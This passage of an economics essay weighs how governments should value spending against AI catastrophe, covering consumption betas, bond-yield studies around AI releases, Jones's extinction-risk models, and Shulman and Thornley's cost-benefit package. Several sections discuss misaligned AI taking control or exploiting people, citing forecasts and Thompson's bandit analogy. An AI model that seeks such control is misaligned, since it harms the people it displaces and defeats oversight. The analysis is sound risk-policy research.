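| Ordinary future | 89% | 89 | 94.4 | 1.06 |
| AI boom | 10% | 10 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| Survivable disaster | 1% | 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Boom or disaster | 11% | 11 | 5.6 | 0.51 |

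The disaster claim is worth slightly more than the boom claim, even though it is only a tenth as likely to pay. A project that pays the same amount in both is worth only about half its expected payment, because it would most likely pay in the boom, when people are already rich. To be worth its expected payment, it would have to pay about 3.8 times as much in the disaster as in the boom.

An official can value a real project by estimating what share of its expected benefit comes from each future, then averaging the figures in the last column using those shares as weights. Public computing capacity that is useful mainly in a boom would get a figure near 0.27. A payment system that runs without AI and is useful mainly in the disaster would get a figure closer to 2.9. The figure for an agency that tests AI models could be anywhere between the two, because the agency might prevent costly faults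 in a boom as well as limit a disaster.

This method can also check Freeman and Groom's premium of −0.5% for projects that work as insurance. That premium raises the present value of a benefit thirty years away by about 16%. If the three futures describe the world in thirty years, that increase is right for a project that gets 5% of its expected benefit from the disaster and the rest from the ordinary future. It would be far too small for a project that produces benefits only in the disaster.

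The sign of a mixed project's premium depends on the assumptions. With the probability of the boom still at 10%, a project that pays equally in the boom and the disaster would have a negative premium if the disaster's probability were above about 4%, or if the disaster cut consumption by more than two-thirds. Stronger risk aversion has a less obvious effect because it reduces the value of the boom payments while increasing the value of the disaster payments.

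| μ | Boom claim | Disaster claim | Equal payment in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 2.9 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 7.9 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 12.6 | 1.17 |

The boom claim always has a positive premium, and the disaster claim always has a negative one. If a project pays off in both a boom and a disaster, officials need numbers to tell whether its premium is positive or negative.

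### If danger grows with prosperity

In the example, the boom and the disaster are separate futures. But if powerful AI causes both, the disaster may strike a society that AI has already made rich.

Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) studied the same problem in climate policy in *The climate beta*, which estimated the consumption beta of cutting carbon emissions. Some earlier studies had treated emission cuts as insurance, on the grounds that they are most valuable if climate change makes people poor. Dietz and colleagues showed that the sign of the beta depends on what is uncertain.

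Suppose nobody knows how fast technology will improve. Rapid progress makes people richer, but a richer economy also emits more carbon, so the planet warms more and each tonne of emissions does more harm. Emission cuts then pay most in rich futures. If damage is proportional to income and rises with warming to the power k, the beta is

k(1 − D) / (1 − (k + 1)D)

where D is the share of output lost to climate damage. With a k of 2 and damage of 5%, the beta is 2.2. If damage rises with warming but not directly with income, it is still about 1.1.

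Now suppose growth is certain, but nobody knows how strongly the climate will respond to emissions. A strong response makes people poorer and emission cuts more valuable, which gives a beta of

−(1 − D) / D

or −19 when damage is 5%.

Dietz and colleagues combined ten sources of uncertainty in 50,000 simulations of a climate and economic model. The overall beta was close to 1 for benefits up to about a century away, because uncertainty about growth affected consumption much more than uncertainty about the climate did.

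This result is sensitive to how much uncertainty about the climate contributes to the variance of consumption. If the two sources of uncertainty are independent, the overall beta is roughly an average of 2.2 and −19, weighted by each source's share of that variance. The overall beta equals 1 if uncertainty about the climate accounts for 6% of the variance, and becomes negative if it accounts for more than about 10%.

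For AI, the corresponding uncertainties are how productive AI becomes and how dangerous it is at a given level of productivity. If the main uncertainty is whether AI will transform the economy, preventing AI disasters may bring the largest benefits in rich futures and so have a positive beta. If people expect the transformation but are unsure how dangerous it will be, prevention is more likely to have a negative beta. The climate figures don't show which uncertainty is larger for AI, but they suggest that the beta can be negative even if uncertainty about danger is not the larger of the two.

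Suppose the disaster in the three futures instead follows a boom, so that consumption falls by 40% from 2 rather than from 1. Survivors then consume 1.2, more than people in the ordinary future. A claim that pays only in this disaster is worth 0.75 times its expected payment, so it has a positive premium even though it pays after a catastrophe. The disaster also destroys twice as much, so a system that protects a fixed share of the economy saves twice as many units. But each unit is worth only a quarter as much as when survivors are poorer, so the system is worth half as much overall.

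A positive beta raises the discount rate, but it also means that benefits grow with the economy, so it is not necessarily a reason to spend less. Dietz and colleagues use annual growth of 2%, with a standard deviation of 4%, and a μ of 2. With these values, a project with a beta of 1 has a discount rate 0.32 percentage points higher than one with a beta of 0, but its expected benefit also grows by about 2.08% a year. If both projects start with the same benefit, the benefit in thirty years has a present value about 70% higher for the project with a beta of 1. An official who adds the premium without allowing for this growth will undervalue prevention.

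### Why beta cannot price survival

All of these calculations value an extra unit of consumption for people who are alive to use it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) points out that an asset's payments after human extinction are worth nothing to investors today.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of extinction, which is equally likely to replace any of the three futures. Every claim in the table then loses 5% of its value, and so does a guaranteed payment, because nobody would be alive to receive either after extinction. Each claim keeps the same value relative to a guaranteed payment, so its risk premium doesn't change. Andrews and Farboodi show more generally that the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on futures in which extra consumption has some value. Comparing risk premiums therefore cannot reveal how likely investors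 think extinction is.

Work to prevent extinction makes extinction less likely, rather than delivering a payoff if it happens. Its value therefore depends on how good it is to be alive, which a beta does not measure. Two officials could agree on μ, every probability and every beta, yet disagree by a factor of a hundred about the value of survival. A research programme that makes AI disasters less severe and less likely to cause extinction therefore needs two calculations, and only the one for the benefit to survivors should use a beta.

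### What interest rates reveal

Interest rates might show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the prospect of either an AI-driven boom or extinction would raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer or to die have less reason to save. In an online post that first made the argument, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

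Low interest rates are much stronger evidence against a high probability of transformation than against a low one. The possibility of a future in which extra money is worthless lowers a bond's price by at most the probability of that future. A 10% chance of extinction or unlimited wealth within thirty years would cut the price of a thirty-year bond by at most 10%, adding no more than 0.35 percentage points to its annual yield. A 50% chance would add up to 2.3 points. In the three-future example, the boom and the disaster together add only 0.2 points.

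A survivable disaster has the opposite effect, because a safe payment is especially valuable to people who have become poor. Raising the probability of such a disaster from 1% to 2% would lower the yield on the thirty-year bond by about 0.06 points. A fall in yields could therefore mean that investors expect smaller gains from AI or that they think an AI disaster is more likely.

Andrews and Farboodi studied the yields on American government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern was not due to a small group of releases, and it remained after controlling for other economic news.

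In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited wealth by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither change is an obvious response to news that AI is advancing faster. Greater uncertainty about consumption seemed to play little part. They therefore also consider explanations in which investors expect faster growth. AI might shift income to wealthy people, who save more of it, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

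Another possibility is that buyers of safe bonds do not share in the boom. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in an abstract posted on Marginal Revolution (*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. An official would be wrong to treat the fall in the risk-free rate as evidence against a boom.

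The pattern in bond yields may also depend on which models researchers include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones, so the average effect was almost zero. Andrews and Farboodi still found that yields fell after they added Meta and DeepSeek, two companies known for open models, so the difference between the studies is unresolved.

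Björkegren also calculates from an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's estimates that the 2023 and 2024 releases together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged about 4.25%. An effect that large ought to make officials cautious about the estimates. Bond yields suggest that investors respond to AI news. But the sign of a premium depends on whether investors expect AI to make most people richer or poorer, and bond yields do not show this.

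### Who gains from an AI boom

A boom raises average consumption, but many people could still lose their incomes. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) uses this possibility to explain the high price of AI shares. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface himself, and an AI system generated most of the paper from his outline and set of tests. The central idea comes from a 2012 model by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, in which investors buy growth shares to protect themselves against innovations that may displace them.

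In Chen's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while other dividends rise by 20%. AI shares therefore pay most when the household is poor. The household would like to insure itself fully, but much of the gain goes to founders and to private companies whose shares it cannot buy.

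With a μ of 4 and a 1% yearly chance of the leap, AI shares are worth 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares 13.3 times. If the chance is 0.5%, the multiples are 15.5 and 11.1. Extinction risk narrows the gap, because shares are useless as insurance if nobody survives. If the yearly chance is 1% but a fifth of the leaps cause extinction, AI shares are worth 20.5 times their dividends and other shares 12.0 times.

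High prices for real AI shares fit this account, but also the simpler explanation that investors expect AI companies to earn more. The paper describes its comparison with actual share prices as imperfect. The paper supports the idea that AI shares could work as insurance, but not any estimate of how much of their price is due to their value as insurance.

The paper's Proposition 3 is less secure. It states that sufficiently risk-averse households would block AI development that benefits society as a whole, because they cannot insure against losing out. Chen writes in the preface that the proposition is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. The proposition also shows that an ordinary utility function can handle survival badly. It gives extinction a utility of zero and every level of consumption a negative utility, which implies that households would be better off extinct.

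Whether or not that proposition holds, the distribution of gains can reverse the sign of a premium. Suppose the boom in the three-future example still doubles average consumption, but nine people in ten fall to 0.75 while the tenth rises to 13.25. A benefit paid in the boom and shared equally by everyone is then worth about 1.5 times its expected payment, instead of 0.27 times. Total consumption is the same in both cases, so an official who estimated the beta from national totals would miss the difference.

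Taxes could make the premium positive again. Chen considers a leap that multiplies total consumption by ten but, without redistribution, would halve the typical household's. If the government took 30% of the winners' consumption and lost more than a quarter of the money to waste, the household would still consume 3.5 times as much as before. An official who gives public computing a positive premium is therefore assuming that the gains from an AI boom will reach most people, through their own incomes or through the state.

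## How much to spend against AI catastrophe, 2023–2026

Economists cannot use a consumption beta to value survival, so those who study AI have turned to the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. They use it to estimate how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, and how much it should spend to reduce that risk.

### Growth against extinction

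*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, working paper 2023, journal article 2024) studies the first question. In the simplest version of the model, each year that AI runs, it raises consumption by a fraction g and has a probability M of killing everyone. When society switches the AI off, survivors keep the consumption level they have reached.

Let L be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts L at about 6 for Americans, from a value of $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of about $40,000. Another year of AI raises consumption by g in every future year, but destroys all those years with probability M. It is worthwhile as long as

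M × L < g

The discount rate does not appear, because the gain and the loss both extend over the whole future. Jones sets g at 10% and tries two invented values of M. If M is 2%, the left side is 12% and society should stop at once. If M is 1%, the left side is 6% and society should continue until L reaches 10.

L rises as people get richer, and how fast it rises depends on μ. If c is consumption relative to today, L is 6 + ln c when μ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and 7c − 1 when μ is 2. The table shows where society should stop when M is 1%.

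| μ | Growth in consumption | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

The results differ so much because utility has a ceiling when μ is above 1. With a μ of 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 7 if consumption is infinite. Growth from AI can therefore raise the utility of a year by at most a sixth, whereas extinction eliminates all of it. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough boom can justify almost any gamble.

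People with different incomes would also disagree about how much risk to accept. With a μ of 2, someone with half the average consumption has an L of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone with twice the average has an L of 13 and would accept less than 0.8%.

### What longer lives add

In a second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start. If people survive, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve mortality, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk that Jones finds worth taking.

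| μ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a μ of 2, infinite consumption would justify a one-in-seven (14%) risk if people's consumption would otherwise stay constant. Ordinary growth would bring them part of the gain anyway, which halves the justifiable risk to 7.1%.

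Longer lives make more difference because the ceiling does not limit the value of extra years. By Jones's formula, with a μ of 2, an AI that halved mortality without raising growth would justify a risk of about 26%.

In Jones's model, the effect of the discount rate depends on whether AI lengthens lives. His standard case discounts future utility at 2% a year, including mortality and net of births. Lowering that to 0.55% cuts the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, the same cut in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, partly because births continue at the same rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster permanently. But even with a fixed number of births a year, a planner who adds up everyone's utility without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50% to double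 the length of life.

These high figures come from comparing AI with a world in which lifespans never improve. If slower and safer research would double lifespans a few decades later, taking the gamble would only bring that gain forward by those decades. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay AI until the risk falls, but the model does not include that option.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a wider set of futures, including some in which a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human flourishing) takes control and people die out only later. They also find that the answer depends on the ceiling. With realistic risk aversion, a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might reject the technology if some risk always remained. Without a ceiling, the planner may accept the risk but would still pay to reduce it. They count only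 AI takeover, so accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the risk.

### The price of a 1% risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what safety is worth. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP. Jones concludes that spending 5% a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

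Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and lost nearly 4% of GDP, largely by cutting back their own activity. An AI risk of 1% is about three times as large. The comparison shows that a rich society will bear a cost this large when it sees a danger, but it is weak evidence about how much to spend. Jones notes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be optimal. The 0.3% is also roughly the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how much risk the precautions removed.

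### What the spending has to achieve

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which no programme can promise. Jones's full model therefore includes the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline, the danger arrives after ten years, half of the 1% risk is beyond anyone's reach, and each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves what remains of the other half. If society spends a share s of GDP every year for ten years,

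remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(10s)

Jones calculates that the best share of GDP to spend, s, is 15.8%, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The recommended share is lower if less of the risk is removable and higher if the planner cares about future people. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2% and varying the other assumptions widely. The recommendation averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. From this Jones draws the main finding that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing.

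The figures in the March 2025 draft are inconsistent with the value of life that Jones assumes. The next table compares what each person would pay over the whole period, assuming a GDP of $85,000 per person, with the value of the reduction in risk. The last row triples the value of life, as Jones does to include one future generation.

| Case | Recommended share of GDP | Total cost per person | Risk removed (percentage points) | Value of the risk removed |
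|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $134,000 | 0.33 | $33,000 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $71,000 | 0.11 | $11,000 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | $197,000 | 0.80 | $80,000 |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% | $50,000 | 0.07 | $7,000 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | $173,000 | 0.38 | $38,000 |
| One future generation included | 29.5% | $251,000 | 0.44 | $132,000 |

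The cost exceeds the benefit in every row, even before discounting. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, since the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as if it used up only one year's income. With the full cost included, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 41 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount would also be zero in most of the simulations. The abstract of the published book chapter repeats the 1% finding, so Jones evidently still held it, but the draft's model does not support it.

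The first estimate avoids this problem and gives officials a simple test. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade costs $8,500 per person. At $10 million per life, that is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Spending 5% a year for two decades costs $85,000 per person and would have to remove 85% of that 1% risk.

### A cheaper package

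In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures and their costs. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take most of their probabilities from Toby Ord: 10% for AI over the next century, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, an American's risk of dying in one in the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

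Shulman and Thornley put the cost of their measures at less than $400 billion over the decade and assume that the measures lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest of the Department of Transportation's values, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit after ten years. At a 7% discount rate, the benefit is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of it goes to people already alive.

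The table repeats the calculation at other rates and shows what the same benefit would be worth if it came in fifty years. The 2% rate is Freeman and Groom's risk-free rate, and 3.5% is the British Treasury's official rate.

| Discount rate | Benefit in 10 years | Benefit in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,270 billion | $1,270 billion |
| 2% | $1,042 billion | $472 billion |
| 3.5% | $901 billion | $227 billion |
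| 7% | $646 billion | $43 billion |

If the danger is ten years away, raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% cuts the benefit by 38%, and the package passes at any rate below about 12%. If it is fifty years away, the same increase cuts the benefit by more than 90% and reverses the decision. Adding a risk premium of one percentage point to the 2% rate lowers the ten-year benefit by only 9%. For anyone who expects the danger this decade, the choice of discount rate matters much less than whether the measures work.

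The two studies differ widely on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, the first dollars lower it at a rate of 0.35 percentage points per year's worth of GDP. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 1.4% of a year's GDP and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, making it about twenty times as effective per dollar. Neither figure was measured. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by imagining a thousand versions of the world that fit present evidence and judging it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

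The package is also mainly about pandemics. Of the $320 billion of costs Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion goes to measures such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. At a 7% discount rate and $7 million per life, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the risk of such a catastrophe from AI is 10% a century, spread evenly, the spending would need to remove roughly one part in 700 of the decade's AI risk. This test is much easier to pass than the one for 1% of GDP a year, and it is the strongest argument for public spending on AI safety at its present low level.

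The argument weakens as spending grows, because the best measures come first and each leaves less risk for the others to remove. In one of Shulman and Thornley's examples, a pathogen escapes with a probability of 10% and then destroys civilisation with a probability of 10%. Halving either probability removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but halving the second after the first removes only another 0.25 points. Each programme also needs larger benefits to justify its cost when a government averts several large catastrophes at once.

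Shulman and Thornley want governments to count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. Giving overwhelming weight to people who may never be born, they argue, would require sacrifices that voters would reject. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster.

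### Whether delay reduces the danger

Governments can also reduce risk by changing the speed of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing all technology usually makes extinction more likely. In their first model the hazard depends on the level of technology, so a society that stopped permanently at a dangerous stage would eventually die out. If that stage has a hazard of 1% a year and lasts fifty years, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving it. If technology moves twice as fast, the stage lasts twenty-five years and the chance is 78%.

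Faster growth helps only if the world later becomes safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, a newer version of the one Thorstad criticised, gives a reason to expect this, because richer societies choose to spend more on safety, so the hazard may rise and then fall. They believe the new version answers his criticism, but it still relies on a planner who responds sensibly to risk. In a later version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

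The first model covers an equal acceleration of everything that affects the hazard, including vaccines, monitoring and safety research, so it does not support speeding up AI alone. In one of their examples, the chance of survival falls to zero when dangerous technology accelerates but protective policies keep their old pace. They also consider danger from each advance itself, such as a risky experiment. If the experiment is equally risky whenever it takes place, hurrying has no effect on survival, and stopping before it avoids the danger.

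*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both kinds of danger in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model. Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development runs at full speed for eighteen months. The group thinks a strict safety regime could lower this to about 40%.

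Gan treats that regime as a twelve-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. At full speed, the total hazard is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% risk (1 − e^(−1.386)). The pause adds 0.018, because the existing model is slightly dangerous, but a year of research reduces the later hazard to 0.493, so the new total is 0.511, or a 40% risk. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce this result, so it isn't evidence that a pause would work. If research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75%, the same pause would leave a risk of about 57%. If research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk to about 76%.

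A government might promise to limit both danger and delay. Gan studies a hazard ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, with no milestone more than a year late. The most advanced model would need protection that cuts its hazard by a factor of 57. No rule can guarantee both limits unless safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as in the fitted case. At 0.69 times, one policy meets both limits. The company puts all its computing power into safety for a year, then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can follow that path with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and it devotes the rest to safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

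Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. Before a government spends a large share of GDP or accepts a year of delay, reducing this uncertainty may be worth more than a better estimate of the discount rate.

### Where the probabilities come from

Jones's 1% is a deliberately cautious benchmark. Estimates cited by Shulman and Thornley and by Gan range from a few per cent to 75%, but they concern different events and periods. Where an estimate covers a stated period, the last column of the table spreads it evenly over that period.

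| Source | Event | Probability | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | AI destroys humanity's potential within a century | 10% | 1.0% |
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2021 | AI destroys humanity's potential before 2070 | Over 10% | Over 2.1% |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group, 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 3.6% |
| Surveys of AI researchers, up to 2025 | Extinction or similarly severe outcomes | Medians of 5–10% | No date given |
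| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Loss of control during eighteen months at full speed | 75% | Depends on when the period begins |

Spreading the risk evenly over time is a simplification, because most forecasters expect the danger to peak when very capable systems first appear. People could also survive a loss of control, so officials who multiply its probability by $10 million per person may overstate the expected deaths. None of these estimates is based on a record of past cases. The surveys have the largest samples, but Shulman and Thornley cite evidence that small changes in the wording of an earlier survey shifted researchers' answers implausibly far. Many respondents have also read the same arguments, so a larger sample would not remove errors they share.

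Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Thompson compares it to a bandit or an autocrat. If several such systems compete for what people produce, one that takes too much will drive people to its rivals. A single patient system would leave people enough to keep producing so that it could take more later. Even one with no long-term interest in people might have to pay in advance for goods they have not yet made. The worst outcome would require a short-sighted system that people can neither punish nor escape.

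This is a reason to give some weight to outcomes in which people survive under worse conditions, where the value of extra consumption in a disaster matters again, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss extinction. Thompson's bargains depend on people producing something useful to the system that it can't get more easily without them. Growiec and Prettner assume that machines do every valuable task better than people, and such machines may have little to gain from keeping people productive.

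### From small risks to large ones

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. They look at the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, for example, or ask people what they would pay for safety. Jones applies this value to a risk a hundred times larger. Simple multiplication becomes less accurate as the risk grows, because each further sacrifice hurts more.

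Weitzman's formula for what people would give up to remove a catastrophe, with a μ of 2, shows by how much. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. If that person pays for safety over ten years, removing a risk q by simple multiplication is worth 18q of each year's consumption. By Weitzman's formula, the most the person would pay is

18q / (1 + 18q)

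| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | Allowing for the growing sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.18% of consumption | 0.18% |
| 1% | 18% | 15% |
| 5% | 90% | 47% |
| 10% | 180% | 64% |

At a 1% risk of catastrophe, simple multiplication overstates the payment by less than a fifth, so the correction changes Jones's first estimate little. At the 5–10% risk reported in surveys of researchers, simple multiplication gives a payment two or three times too high. The corrected payments are still very large, and they apply only to programmes that remove the whole risk.

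A worker who accepts a dangerous job expects their family to survive them and inherit their savings. In an extinction, the family would die too and the savings would be useless, so people might pay more for protection. Shulman and Thornley suggest placing a higher value on preventing these deaths for another reason, that dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic is worse than dying in a road accident. Some agencies have similarly recommended higher values for cancer deaths. Nobody has observed what people pay to avoid dying together with everyone they know, so the size of either adjustment is a guess.
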